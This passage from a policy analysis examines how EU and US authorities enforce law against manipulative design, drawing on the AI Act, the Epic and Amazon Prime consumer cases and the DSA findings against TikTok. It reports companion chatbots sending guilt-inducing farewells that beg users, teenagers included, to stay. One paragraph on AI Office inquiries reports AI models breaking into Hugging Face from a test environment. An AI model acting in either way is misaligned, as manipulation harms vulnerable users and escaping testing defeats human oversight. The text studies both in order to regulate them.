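Most companion chatbots are not high-risk under the Act. The European Commission concluded in its review that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed high-risk uses. Chatbots that recognise emotions are an exception, but the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A companion that infers sadness from a user's voice could therefore qualify, but one that analyses only typed messages would not. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

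For an ordinary companion app, a national authority has to rely on Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product surveillance. The authority can demand documents, technical specifications and compliance data, and get access to embedded software where necessary. Its inspectors can make unannounced visits. They can also acquire samples under a cover identity, which should allow them to open test accounts while posing as teenagers.

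These powers may be enough for most purposes. A language model's source code reveals little about why it produces messages begging people to stay, because the model learns this behaviour in training. Internal experiments on session length, records of which answers the company rewarded and logs of real conversations would be more useful. An authority can argue well that all of these are data on compliance, though a company may dispute how much the wording covers.

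Enforcement is harder when an app runs on another company's model. The app's provider can say that the model produced the app's pleading and that the provider has no further information. Under Article 75(3), a national authority can ask the AI Office to obtain information about a general-purpose model, but only when investigating a high-risk system.

The AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows the Office to order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep relevant data and documents, whether or not the systems are high-risk. An order to keep data could be very valuable in a case about a companion chatbot, where the main evidence is months of conversations that the company might otherwise delete.

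### Who supervises chatbots since the Omnibus

The original Act put the AI Office in charge of overseeing systems whose provider had also made the underlying general-purpose model. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described as further centralisation. The final Omnibus made the Office's responsibility exclusive and extended it to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. A group can therefore no longer shift oversight of its chatbot from the AI Office to a national authority by putting the chatbot in a subsidiary.

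The Omnibus also gave the AI Office supervision of chatbots that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that qualify as one themselves, regardless of who made the model. National authorities still supervise outside deployers of these chatbots, such as a school that gives one to its pupils.

A national authority that suspects a violation by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to take the case. The Office has up to four months to reply and may refuse if it gives reasons. If it investigates, it must send the company its preliminary findings before finding a violation. It can also accept binding commitments from the company and close the case. This could change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, but it would not produce a ruling on what counts as manipulation.

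Article 75c leaves some doubt about the fines in such cases. It refers to all the penalties in the Act, including the maximum of €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, but then places violations of "any applicable provision" under the lower maximum of €15 million or 3%. A company could argue that the lower maximum applies to the bans too, but this argument looks weak because the reference to the higher maximum would then serve no purpose.

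For chatbots on very large platforms, the Omnibus treats DSA risk assessments and audits as the starting point. But authorities need the company's consent to use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse. If Commission staff in a DSA investigation found internal research on teenagers' compulsive chatbot use, the AI Office might have to request the same documents again.

The detailed enforcement procedure was still in draft in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The institute supported most of the rules it discussed but wanted better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. They could include researchers and former employees, whose evidence may be important in a manipulation case.

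### Few authorities and other priorities

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the European Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It is not a count of working authorities, because a country may have chosen one without notifying the Commission. In May 2026, the Commission still described the designations as unfinished. It is unclear how many people the national authorities have assigned to enforcing the bans.

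The AI Office also has limited resources. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the Office but gives no number and leaves funding to the normal budget procedure.

People worried about companion chatbots have also had other places to complain. SAICC, which campaigns on these apps, says its members complained to Belgium's data protection authority and the country's consumer contact point. Dewitte's *The risks of AI companion chatbots* identifies the target as Chai Research, which makes one of the apps in the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues. Dewitte's examples of language models, such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, suggest the complaint predates the AI Act's bans.

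The AI Office's first known inquiries concern AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not AI that exploits psychological vulnerabilities. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

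The Office understandably began there, because a hacked company can say what happened and when, and its servers may have recorded it. A teenager who has become dependent on a chatbot may not think of it as an incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers even the hacking cases. One issue is whether it covers models that escape during testing, a question that would not arise with a companion app already on sale.

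### The May 2026 review

The Commission must consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing. For its first review, published in May 2026, it would consider an amendment only if it found seriously harmful practices that the list did not cover and that other EU laws did not adequately address.

Most member states saw no need for one. They told the European Commission that they had too little experience and too few cases to judge the bans, and that it would be better to wait. This was reasonable, because the Commission asked them at a meeting on 13 May 2025, about three months after the bans took effect and more than a year before the investigative powers did.

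The public consultation in the summer of 2025 drew 547 responses, and just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans. The Commission counted people who did not answer the question as satisfied with the existing list, so the consultation is weak evidence of support for that list. Only five responses came from consumer organisations, compared with 150 from companies.

The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, covering January 2024 to May 2025, and selected about 30% for closer analysis. About two thirds of those, roughly 750 incidents, fell under one of the Act's bans or came close enough to need checking. These figures are weak evidence about manipulation in particular. The Commission's examples of incidents that the bans appeared to cover involved biometric identification and emotion recognition at work. The database also relies mostly on news reports, which are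 more likely to cover a suicide than months of poor sleep.

Several respondents raised companion chatbots, dark patterns and addictive design. The Commission said that points (a) and (b) already cover the most harmful examples of the last two. It was more cautious about chatbots, saying that companion and mental support chatbots "may fall" under the bans if they manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and that the most harmful self-help chatbots "potentially" do. It named no product that violates the bans and promised to monitor the market.

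The decision to leave these parts of the list unchanged was reasonable given the available evidence, but that evidence could not show whether the bans work, because no authority had yet held powers under the Act to enforce them. The Commission acknowledged this, writing that a more substantive evaluation would have to wait. Its next review is also due in 2026 and will be able to draw on only a few months of enforcement.

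### The new ban on sexual deepfake tools

The review did identify one likely gap. The European Commission concluded that points (a) and (b) do not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These systems cause serious harm, but not by manipulating the victims into harmful behaviour.

The Omnibus added a ban on such systems, which took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider violates it by marketing a system intended to create this material. A system with another purpose is also illegal if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification. Businesses and other deployers violate the ban if they use a system to create such material.

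The maximum fine is the same as for manipulation, but the proof required is quite different. An authority can test what the system produces and examine its safeguards, without having to show that anyone's behaviour changed or that a particular person suffered significant harm. The European Parliament and Council expressly protect legitimate testing for compliance with the ban on child abuse material. A company can defend itself by showing that its filters and other measures match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the risk. Disputes would mostly be about engineering, where an authority can repeat its tests.

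The same approach could work for companion chatbots. Legislators could ban chatbots that foreseeably and repeatedly pressure children to stay in a conversation and lack adequate safeguards against this. An authority could then use test conversations like those of De Freitas and colleagues as direct evidence of a violation.

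## Fortnite and Amazon Prime: cases under consumer law

Consumer authorities have gone further against manipulative design than the AI Act's enforcers. In the United States, the FTC has obtained large settlements over the video game Fortnite and the Amazon Prime subscription, and the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) has fined Fortnite's developer, Epic Games. These cases were about buttons, countdown timers and checkout pages, which an investigator can record and show to a judge. None concerned AI that adapts to its user, but they show what kind of evidence has persuaded a court or led a company to settle.

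### How EU law tests for an unfair practice

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) blacklists certain practices as unfair in all circumstances. These include false claims that an offer will end very soon, and advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade an adult to buy it for them. An authority only has to show that the company used such a practice, not that it affected consumers.

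For other practices, the authority also has to show a likely effect on a consumer's decision. A practice can be misleading, for example by giving false information, or aggressive, for example by putting undue pressure on people. A general clause prohibits practices that are neither if they fall short of professional diligence (the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a business) and materially distort the average consumer's behaviour or are likely to do so.

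The decision need not be a purchase. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission also counts a decision to continue using a service, such as scrolling further through a feed. On this reading, consumer law covers the fifteen-year-old's decision to stay in the bedtime conversation for another forty minutes. But the guidance does not bind courts, and the cases below are all about money.

The average consumer is a legal standard, so a court can apply it without a survey of real consumers. The separate standard for vulnerable groups applies only if the group is clearly identifiable and its vulnerability comes from age, mental or physical infirmity, or credulity. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has no equivalent to credulity. The credulity ground in consumer law might help protect people who readily believe that a chatbot has feelings, but an authority would have to show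 that they form an identifiable group.

Taken literally, the standard of a reasonably careful adult describes someone who reads the small print and ignores countdown timers. That would make it hard to apply to dark patterns, which work because people are often hasty or distracted. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22) on 14 November 2024. An Italian lender had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies and had them sign both contracts at the same time. The Italian competition authority considered this aggressive because the presentation could lead customers to believe that they would not get the loan without the insurance. Psychologists call it framing when the presentation of a choice affects what people choose.

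The Court kept the standard of the reasonably careful consumer, but accepted that cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement) can impair such a consumer's ability to decide. It did not accept that selling the two products together is always unfair, so an authority must show that the practice distorts decisions in the particular circumstances. The authority may then order a cooling-off period between the two signatures, unless a milder remedy would work equally well.

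The ruling therefore lets authorities use behavioural science, but they must do more than name a bias. For example, an authority that objected to a chatbot's guilt-inducing farewells would still need evidence that the farewells were likely to change how that app's users behave.

### The Dutch case against Epic

Fortnite is free to play. Epic earns money by selling outfits, dances and other cosmetic items, mostly for V-Bucks, a currency that players buy with real money. ACM became interested in May 2019, when it heard at an academic conference about a University of Amsterdam study on how the game affects children's judgement. The investigation covered what Dutch players saw between December 2020 and December 2021. The resulting *Decision of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2023) is dated 18 December 2023, but ACM released it on 14 May 2024, according to *Lessons From Epic's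 Dutch Fine For Unfair Marketing To Kids* (Azim-Khan, Chakrabarti and Cooper, 2024). This gap is why sources give different years for the fine.

ACM first decided to judge Fortnite from the perspective of an average player under 18. Epic said it did not specifically target children, but ACM pointed to the game's cartoon style, the absence of blood, the dances popular with children, the age rating of 12 and Epic's licences for toys and school supplies. A survey of parents found that 27% of Dutch children had played the game in 2021. ACM also took Epic's parental controls as evidence that the company knew children were playing.

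The simplest violation involved false timers. On several consecutive days in almost every month from February to December 2021, officials recorded which sets of licensed items were on sale. Each set had a timer counting down from 24 hours, but half of the 60 sets stayed on sale longer. Officials tracked 14 of them from beginning to end, and these were on sale for an average of 15 days. Epic's contracts with the rights holders confirmed that it had planned to sell the sets for several days.

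Epic replied that its website explained the timers. ACM answered that a child deciding whether to buy something in the shop would not look for an explanation on the website, and that the explanation covered other parts of the shop anyway. Because false time limits are on the blacklist, ACM needed little evidence beyond dated recordings of the shop.

The second violation was also on the blacklist. In-game advertisements told children to "Buy Battle Pass", "Get it now" or "Grab it". The buy button was yellow and preselected, while the button to close the advertisement was blue and less prominent. Epic argued that children could pay with V-Bucks they had earned by playing. ACM calculated that a child could earn at most 300 V-Bucks per season, but the advertised Battle Pass upgrade cost 950. In any case, the ban applies to the advertisement, so ACM did not have to prove that any child had bought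 anything.

The hardest part of the case concerned accurate timers. Two other sections of the shop did change every 24 hours, but only some items disappeared, and players could not tell which ones would go or when they would return. Labels such as "rare" and "legendary" reflected an item's price more than how often it was on sale. A child who played after school had only the evening to decide. ACM concluded that the combination created artificial scarcity, exploited children's fear of missing out and fell short of professional diligence.

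This time, ACM had to show a likely effect on children's decisions. It relied on the parents' survey, in which 37% of the children who played had made purchases, and on published research about scarcity, impulse buying and adolescents' self-control, but did not run an experiment with the shop. Epic submitted an expert opinion that criticised the studies one by one. Several studies showed only correlations. One study was a student thesis based on online comments, another came from a journal for readers aged 8 to 15, and two of the Fortnite studies might have used the same data.

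ACM conceded many of these points but replied that the studies supported one another and fitted established theory. This is not scientific proof that the timers caused particular purchases, and Epic was right that nobody had measured the timers' effect. However, ACM only needed to show that the design was likely to influence children, and the research was reasonable evidence of that.

The District Court of Rotterdam agreed on 14 January 2026. *Dutch court upholds Fortnite fine for UCPD violations* (2026), a post on a European consumer law blog, explains that the court did not require proof of actual influence, only an analysis that made it sufficiently plausible. The court cited the share of players who made purchases and research showing that many children later regretted them. The share of players who made purchases shows only that many children could have been affected. The regret is better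 evidence, though people also regret purchases from honest shops.

The ruling is less clear about older teenagers. ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam* (2026) reports that the court approved of judging the game from the perspective of under-18s. But according to the blog post, the court did not examine in detail whether the blacklist's ban on urging "children" to buy should treat older teenagers differently. It considered that question relevant only to the size of the fine, which Epic did not dispute. Epic also did not contest the false timers in court. Both sides could appeal to the highest Dutch court for such cases, but there is no public sign that either did.

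ACM fined Epic €1,125,000, split equally between the two blacklist violations. That is a small sum for Epic, and the changes to the shop probably matter more. ACM did not fine Epic for the accurate timers, partly because its published guidelines had not described such a combination of features. Instead, it ordered Epic to tell children when each item would leave the shop and give them more time to decide. Epic offered to remove the timers and rarity labels worldwide, show the date each item would leave the shop, and hide from Dutch players under 18 any item on sale for less than 48 hours. According to ACM, Epic then complied with the order.

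### The American case against Epic

Under section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC applies separate tests to deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. If a company targets a group such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

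A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A practice can meet this test without deceiving anyone. The test has no special category for vulnerable people, but a child may be unable to avoid a harm that an adult could avoid easily.

The FTC's case against Epic concerned the same game as ACM's, but mostly different conduct. The FTC objected to charges that players or their parents had never agreed to, while ACM objected to pressure on children who did intend to buy. Axios' *Epic Games fined $520 million in FTC's Fortnite privacy case* (2022) reported on 19 December that Epic had settled, agreeing to pay $245 million in refunds over its billing practices and a separate $275 million penalty over children's privacy.

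According to the FTC, Epic saved the account holder's credit card by default, so a child could buy V-Bucks at the press of a button. On phones, the button for previewing an item was very close to the one for buying it. On PlayStation, players pressed the square button to buy some items and the cross button to buy others. Some people reported purchases made while the game was loading or waking from sleep mode. If customers disputed a charge with their credit card company, Epic locked their account and they lost access to everything else they had paid for.

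These facts fit the unfairness test well. Each charge might be small, but there were a great many. Parents could not easily avoid charges they did not know their child could make, and the confusing buttons had no apparent benefit for players.

Epic had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. Internal messages helped show that it knew about the problem and had rejected ways to solve it. One employee called the lack of a confirmation screen "a bit of a dark UX [user experience] pattern". Epic decided against adding one partly because it would reduce "impulse purchases". The employee who helped design the refund process reported that he had put the link in an obscure place and that "not a single player" had found it in the latest round of user testing. When he asked whether to make it easier to find, a superior told him it was perfect where it was.

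The user test is especially useful evidence because Epic itself measured how players responded to its design. An outside researcher could repeat such a test, but a company would find its own results harder to dismiss. The same would be true of a chatbot provider's experiments on session length.

Complaints were much less important in the Dutch case. Epic pointed out that few people had complained, and ACM answered that children and their parents would mostly not know that the shop had influenced them inappropriately. Both authorities' positions were reasonable, because an unwanted charge appears on a credit card statement, whereas a child who buys an outfit under time pressure may think it was a free choice. Conversations with a companion chatbot are more like the child's purchase, so an authority should not expect many complaints.

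Because Epic settled, no court tested the FTC's evidence. After a public comment period, the FTC approved a final order that requires consent before Epic charges anyone and prohibits it from locking accounts over disputed charges. Refunds took longer, with the FTC (2025) sending players more than $72 million in December 2024 and more than $126 million in June 2025. Some recipients had been charged as early as 2017. The FTC said it would send more payments in 2026.

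### Amazon Prime: joining and leaving

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 under the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). ROSCA, a 2010 law, covers online subscriptions and other arrangements in which a company treats silence as consent to further charges. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, it requires a company to disclose all material terms clearly, obtain express consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The company must disclose the terms before it obtains billing information. A first violation of ROSCA can lead to a fine, unlike most first violations of section 5 of the FTC Act.

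The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the sign-up process screen by screen. Shoppers who were not members typically saw a page offering Prime on their way to the checkout. A large orange button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" enrolled them in a free trial that would turn into a paid subscription. To refuse, they had to find a less conspicuous link stating that they did not want fast, free shipping. The price and the automatic renewal were in small print, which many phone users could see only by scrolling down. In one version of the phone checkout, Amazon enrolled people even if they then abandoned their order.

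Signing up for Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling online took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about a long war. Members first had to find the right menu entry, which was the eleventh item in the third column. They eventually reached an "End Membership" button, which only took them to the start of the cancellation process. Amazon used Iliad from 2016 until about April 2023, when it simplified the process under pressure from the FTC.

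Amazon's own documents supported the claim that many people had joined Prime by accident. In an early 2019 survey, some members who cancelled said they had never meant to join (the percentage is redacted). A 2019 memo listed "customers sign up without knowing they did" as a problem. In a draft memo from late 2020, designers and researchers described the company's use of techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". After the settlement, the FTC published further staff comments, including one that called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

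According to the FTC, a senior vice-president at Amazon told staff in June 2019 to address accidental enrolment only if they could keep subscriber numbers up. A clearer sign-up process was rejected in an internal memo because it would cause a "shock" to business performance, and in December 2020 executives decided to reverse changes that would have helped. Employees had also developed simpler ways to cancel, but Amazon did not adopt them at the time.

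These documents are strong evidence that Amazon knew its design affected people's choices, but weaker evidence of how many people it misled. A clearer page might also put off shoppers who would have joined knowingly and been happy with Prime, so the drop in sign-ups could overstate the number of accidental members. Surveys of people who cancel could understate it, because they miss anyone who is still paying without having noticed.

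### What the judge decided before the settlement

On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun decided part of the case without a trial. He found that Amazon had collected billing information before disclosing Prime's terms, which "violates the plain text of ROSCA" (MLex, *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon*, 2025). MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* reports that the evidence was images of Amazon's own website. Amazon argued that it disclosed the terms at the same time as it obtained consent to use the billing information. According to Courthouse News, the judge found this argument inconsistent with the law's wording and concluded that no reasonable jury could side with Amazon on the point.

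The FTC's clearest victory before trial concerned the order of two steps in a checkout, although it had spent pages describing misleading buttons and internal memos. Like a missing safeguard, this violation could be established without deciding how the average shopper understood the orange button.

The judge left it to a jury to decide whether Amazon's cancellation process was simple. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) explains that the "End Membership" button did not end the membership and that customers had to confirm three more times. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the process was "simple" even with every screen in evidence. Terms such as "significant harm" in the AI Act leave even more room for disagreement.

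According to Goodwin, the judge also ruled before trial that two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, were liable to the extent that Amazon was, because they had known about the alleged problems or been recklessly indifferent to them. Internal memos can matter most on this point, because screenshots of what customers saw cannot show what an executive knew. The judge also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague.

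The trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled three days later. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes that neither the company nor the executives admitted guilt. The pretrial findings remained on record. The final order, reproduced in OpenClassActions' *Amazon FTC Settlement Information*, restates that Prime is subject to ROSCA and that Amazon violated it.

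Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, so the refunds come to about $43 per person. The $2.5 billion total is a tenth of the $25 billion that Prime fees brought in each year, according to the FTC's complaint.

The table lists the main evidence in the three cases.

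| Case | Point at issue | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM v. Epic | The game appeals to children | Game design, age rating, toy licences, survey of parents | The court agreed with ACM |
| ACM v. Epic | The timers were false | Recordings of the shop on consecutive days, licensing contracts | Epic did not contest this in court |
| ACM v. Epic | Advertisements urged children to buy | Screenshots showing the wording and design of the buttons | The court agreed with ACM |
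| ACM v. Epic | Time pressure was likely to change decisions | Survey of parents, published studies; Epic's expert disputed them | The court found the effect plausible |
| FTC v. Epic | Players faced unwanted charges | More than a million complaints, design of the buttons | Settled |
| FTC v. Epic | Epic knew and hid the refund option | Staff messages, internal user test | Settled |
| FTC v. Amazon | Billing details came before the terms | Images of the checkout | The judge ruled for the FTC |
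| FTC v. Amazon | People joined without real consent | Sign-up screens, internal surveys and memos | Settled before a verdict |
| FTC v. Amazon | Cancelling was not simple | Screens and number of steps | The judge left this to a jury; settled |

### The ordered changes and the lost cancellation rule

Amazon must now give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, which may no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must disclose the price, renewal and cancellation terms before it collects billing details. Members must be able to cancel easily through the medium they used to join. An independent supervisor oversees the refunds. The obligations apply to Amazon for ten years, according to Proskauer's *Beyond the Click to Cancel Rule*.

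California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* (2025) reports that Amazon played down the order, saying its requirements largely matched the process the company had already used for several years. This is at least partly true of cancellation, because Amazon had simplified Iliad shortly before the lawsuit. So consumers got some of the benefit from the investigation itself, two years before the settlement. But the order makes it much riskier for Amazon to go back to the old design.

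The FTC had tried to impose similar duties on the whole economy. In October 2024, it adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required businesses to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. Unlike ROSCA, the rule would also have covered subscriptions sold by phone or in person. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck it down on 8 July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which the law requires for rules with large economic effects. The judges did not decide that the FTC lacked the power to adopt such a rule.

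In December 2025, the FTC asked for public comments on a petition to restart the rulemaking. Until there is a new rule, the agency has to enforce ROSCA company by company, and the detailed terms of the Amazon order bind only Amazon and the two executives.

ROSCA already applies to companion apps with paid subscriptions, but it mainly governs how people sign up and cancel. It would not stop a chatbot from begging a user to stay for another conversation. It might restrict such pleading if a company made subscribers cancel through the chatbot itself. ROSCA requires a simple way to stop recurring charges, and the process would be hard to call simple if the chatbot pleaded with subscribers at every step.

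### Consumer cases about AI products

Consumer authorities have begun to apply the same laws to AI products. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated the Chinese chatbot provider DeepSeek because it had not warned users clearly enough that the chatbot could make things up. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek committed to more prominent warnings. DeepSeek changed its product, but the authority made no finding that the company had broken the law, as in many cases that end with commitments.

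Microsoft raised the price of Microsoft 365, its office software package, after adding the AI assistant Copilot, and in October 2025 Australia's consumer authority sued the company over the increase. The authority alleged that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept the higher price or cancel. Subscribers discovered a cheaper plan without Copilot only after they had started to cancel. The evidence is much like that in the Amazon case: emails, screens and the order in which customers saw them.

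In both cases, the authority could examine what the company had told customers about its AI without having to show how the AI influenced anyone in conversation. The FTC has started to examine that influence, which is harder to show, in its inquiry into companion chatbots, but an inquiry gathers information and does not establish that a company broke the law.

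## TikTok and Meta: cases about addictive feeds

A social media feed changes with each user's behaviour, unlike Fortnite's shop or Amazon's checkout. In 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that the design of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook breaches the Digital Services Act (DSA), and juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. None of these results is final.

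### How a feed learns what holds attention

A recommender system is software that selects what to show each user from a large stock of items. TikTok's For You feed selects short videos. For each candidate video, a model trained on earlier behaviour predicts how the user will react, and the feed shows the videos with the highest scores. An internal TikTok document that The New York Times described in December 2021 contained a simplified formula for the score:

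P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(play time) × V(play time) + P(play) × V(play)

P is the predicted probability of a reaction, E is the expected viewing time, and V is the value TikTok assigns to each kind of reaction. The formula doesn't include whether people are glad they watched.

Suppose the fifteen-year-old from the bedtime conversation has quarrelled with a friend and watches a video about loneliness for 25 seconds instead of the usual eight. The expected viewing time for similar videos rises, so more of them reach the top of the ranking. The teenager watches some of these too, and the expected viewing time rises further. This can happen without the teenager searching, following anyone or pressing a button.

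TikTok relies heavily on implicit signals such as viewing time, which people give without trying to, alongside explicit ones such as likes, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), and some users complain that the "not interested" option doesn't work well. This may be partly because someone who presses it once and then watches forty similar videos to the end has given one signal against the topic and forty in favour.

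A feed can exploit weak self-control without anyone intending it. Ranking by expected viewing time favours whatever is hardest to stop watching. A tired teenager may keep watching late at night because stopping takes effort, but in the data this looks the same as enthusiasm. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the moments when people might stop, by loading new items endlessly and starting the next video without a tap. Push notifications bring people back after they have left.

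Recital 81 of the DSA mentions interfaces that "intentionally or unintentionally" exploit the weaknesses and inexperience of minors, so an authority using the DSA can avoid the argument about the word "purposefully" in the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This seems to cover addictive feeds, but Article 25(2) excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR covers, and consumer law covers most of what businesses do to influence consumers. If a decision to keep scrolling counts as a consumer's decision, as the Commission's guidance on the UCPD suggests, a company could argue that Article 25 does not apply to its feed.

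The Commission has used Article 25 for narrower disputes. In December 2025, it fined the platform X €120 million, partly for violating Article 25 with paid blue checkmarks that misled people about whether X had verified an account.

Under Article 28, platforms that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this duty recommend switching off autoplay and push notifications by default for minors, and giving their explicit feedback priority over their viewing behaviour.

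Articles 34 and 35 apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The legal scholars Baranowska and Malgieri point out in *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the listed risks include serious negative consequences for physical and mental well-being, and that recital 83 mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Article 35 requires the companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks.

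Under these two articles, the Commission has to show that the company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, not that a feed harmed a particular person or changed anyone's decision. This is similar to proving that a safeguard is missing, except that the Commission also needs some evidence of how people respond to the safeguard, because it must be "effective".

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives outside researchers access to data from the largest platforms. Researchers apply to a national coordinator, which checks that they are independent, that they can keep the data secure and that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU. The coordinator then sends the request to the platform, which has 15 days to seek changes, for example to protect trade secrets. Under Commission rules that took effect in October 2025, the data may include results of A/B tests, in which a company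 shows different versions of a feature to different users. These results could show much more reliably than outside observation whether autoplay lengthens sessions.

Researchers also have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the platforms. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta had made this data too burdensome to obtain.

### The TikTok Lite reward programme

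The fastest DSA case about addictive design concerned TikTok Lite, a slimmed-down version of the app. In April 2024, TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April because it suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing the risks, especially the risk of addiction among children. It also threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok did so itself two days later. On 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made TikTok's commitments binding. TikTok had to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and could not launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal.

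The TikTok Lite case moved quickly partly because the main question was whether TikTok had carried out an assessment before the launch, which could be settled from its documents. The programme was also new and separate from the main app, so TikTok could give it up easily. The company has much more reason to defend the For You feed, its main product. Because the TikTok Lite case ended in commitments, it produced no ruling on what makes a design addictive.

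### The findings on TikTok's addictive design

The Commission opened a broader investigation into TikTok in February 2024. On 6 February 2026, it issued preliminary findings, which set out its case so that TikTok can reply before any decision. The findings named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system.

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These indicators are sensible because TikTok already has the data and can use it without diagnosing anyone with an addiction. Heavy use at night does not prove compulsion, since some teenagers may be enjoying themselves, but a company assessing the risk should at least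 look at it.

The Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards ineffective. Users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. Internal TikTok documents that became public in October 2024 through a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky show how an authority could test whether such safeguards work. TikTok had measured the effect of its time-limit tool and found that teenagers' average daily use fell only from about 108.5 minutes to 107.

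It is unclear whether the Commission has similar figures. It says it analysed TikTok's internal data and documents, reviewed the scientific research and interviewed experts, including some on behavioural addiction, but it has not published the file. Documents from American lawsuits are therefore a useful check on what companies tell European authorities. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a report from Georgetown University, compares the two for TikTok and Meta.

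The Commission's weakest claim may be that constant new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode". Baranowska and Malgieri support action against addictive design but warn against overstating the health evidence or reducing behaviour to brain chemistry. They suggest assessing whether a design predictably reduces control for a meaningful share of users, which an authority can do without showing clinical addiction in each case. TikTok's time-use data would be more persuasive evidence of this than a general statement about brains.

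The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

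The Commission issued separate findings about minors' accounts on 24 July. It objected that children aged 13 to 15 can easily switch their accounts from private to public, and that anyone on the internet can see the accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*). An investigator can establish these facts by opening a few accounts. TikTok responded more mildly than before, promising to review the findings and engage constructively.

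### Rabbit holes in the For You feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued its third set of findings of the year against TikTok. These findings concern what the feed shows rather than how people scroll through it. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect: the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that, as far as they knew, no authority anywhere had taken similar action against engagement-based recommendations.

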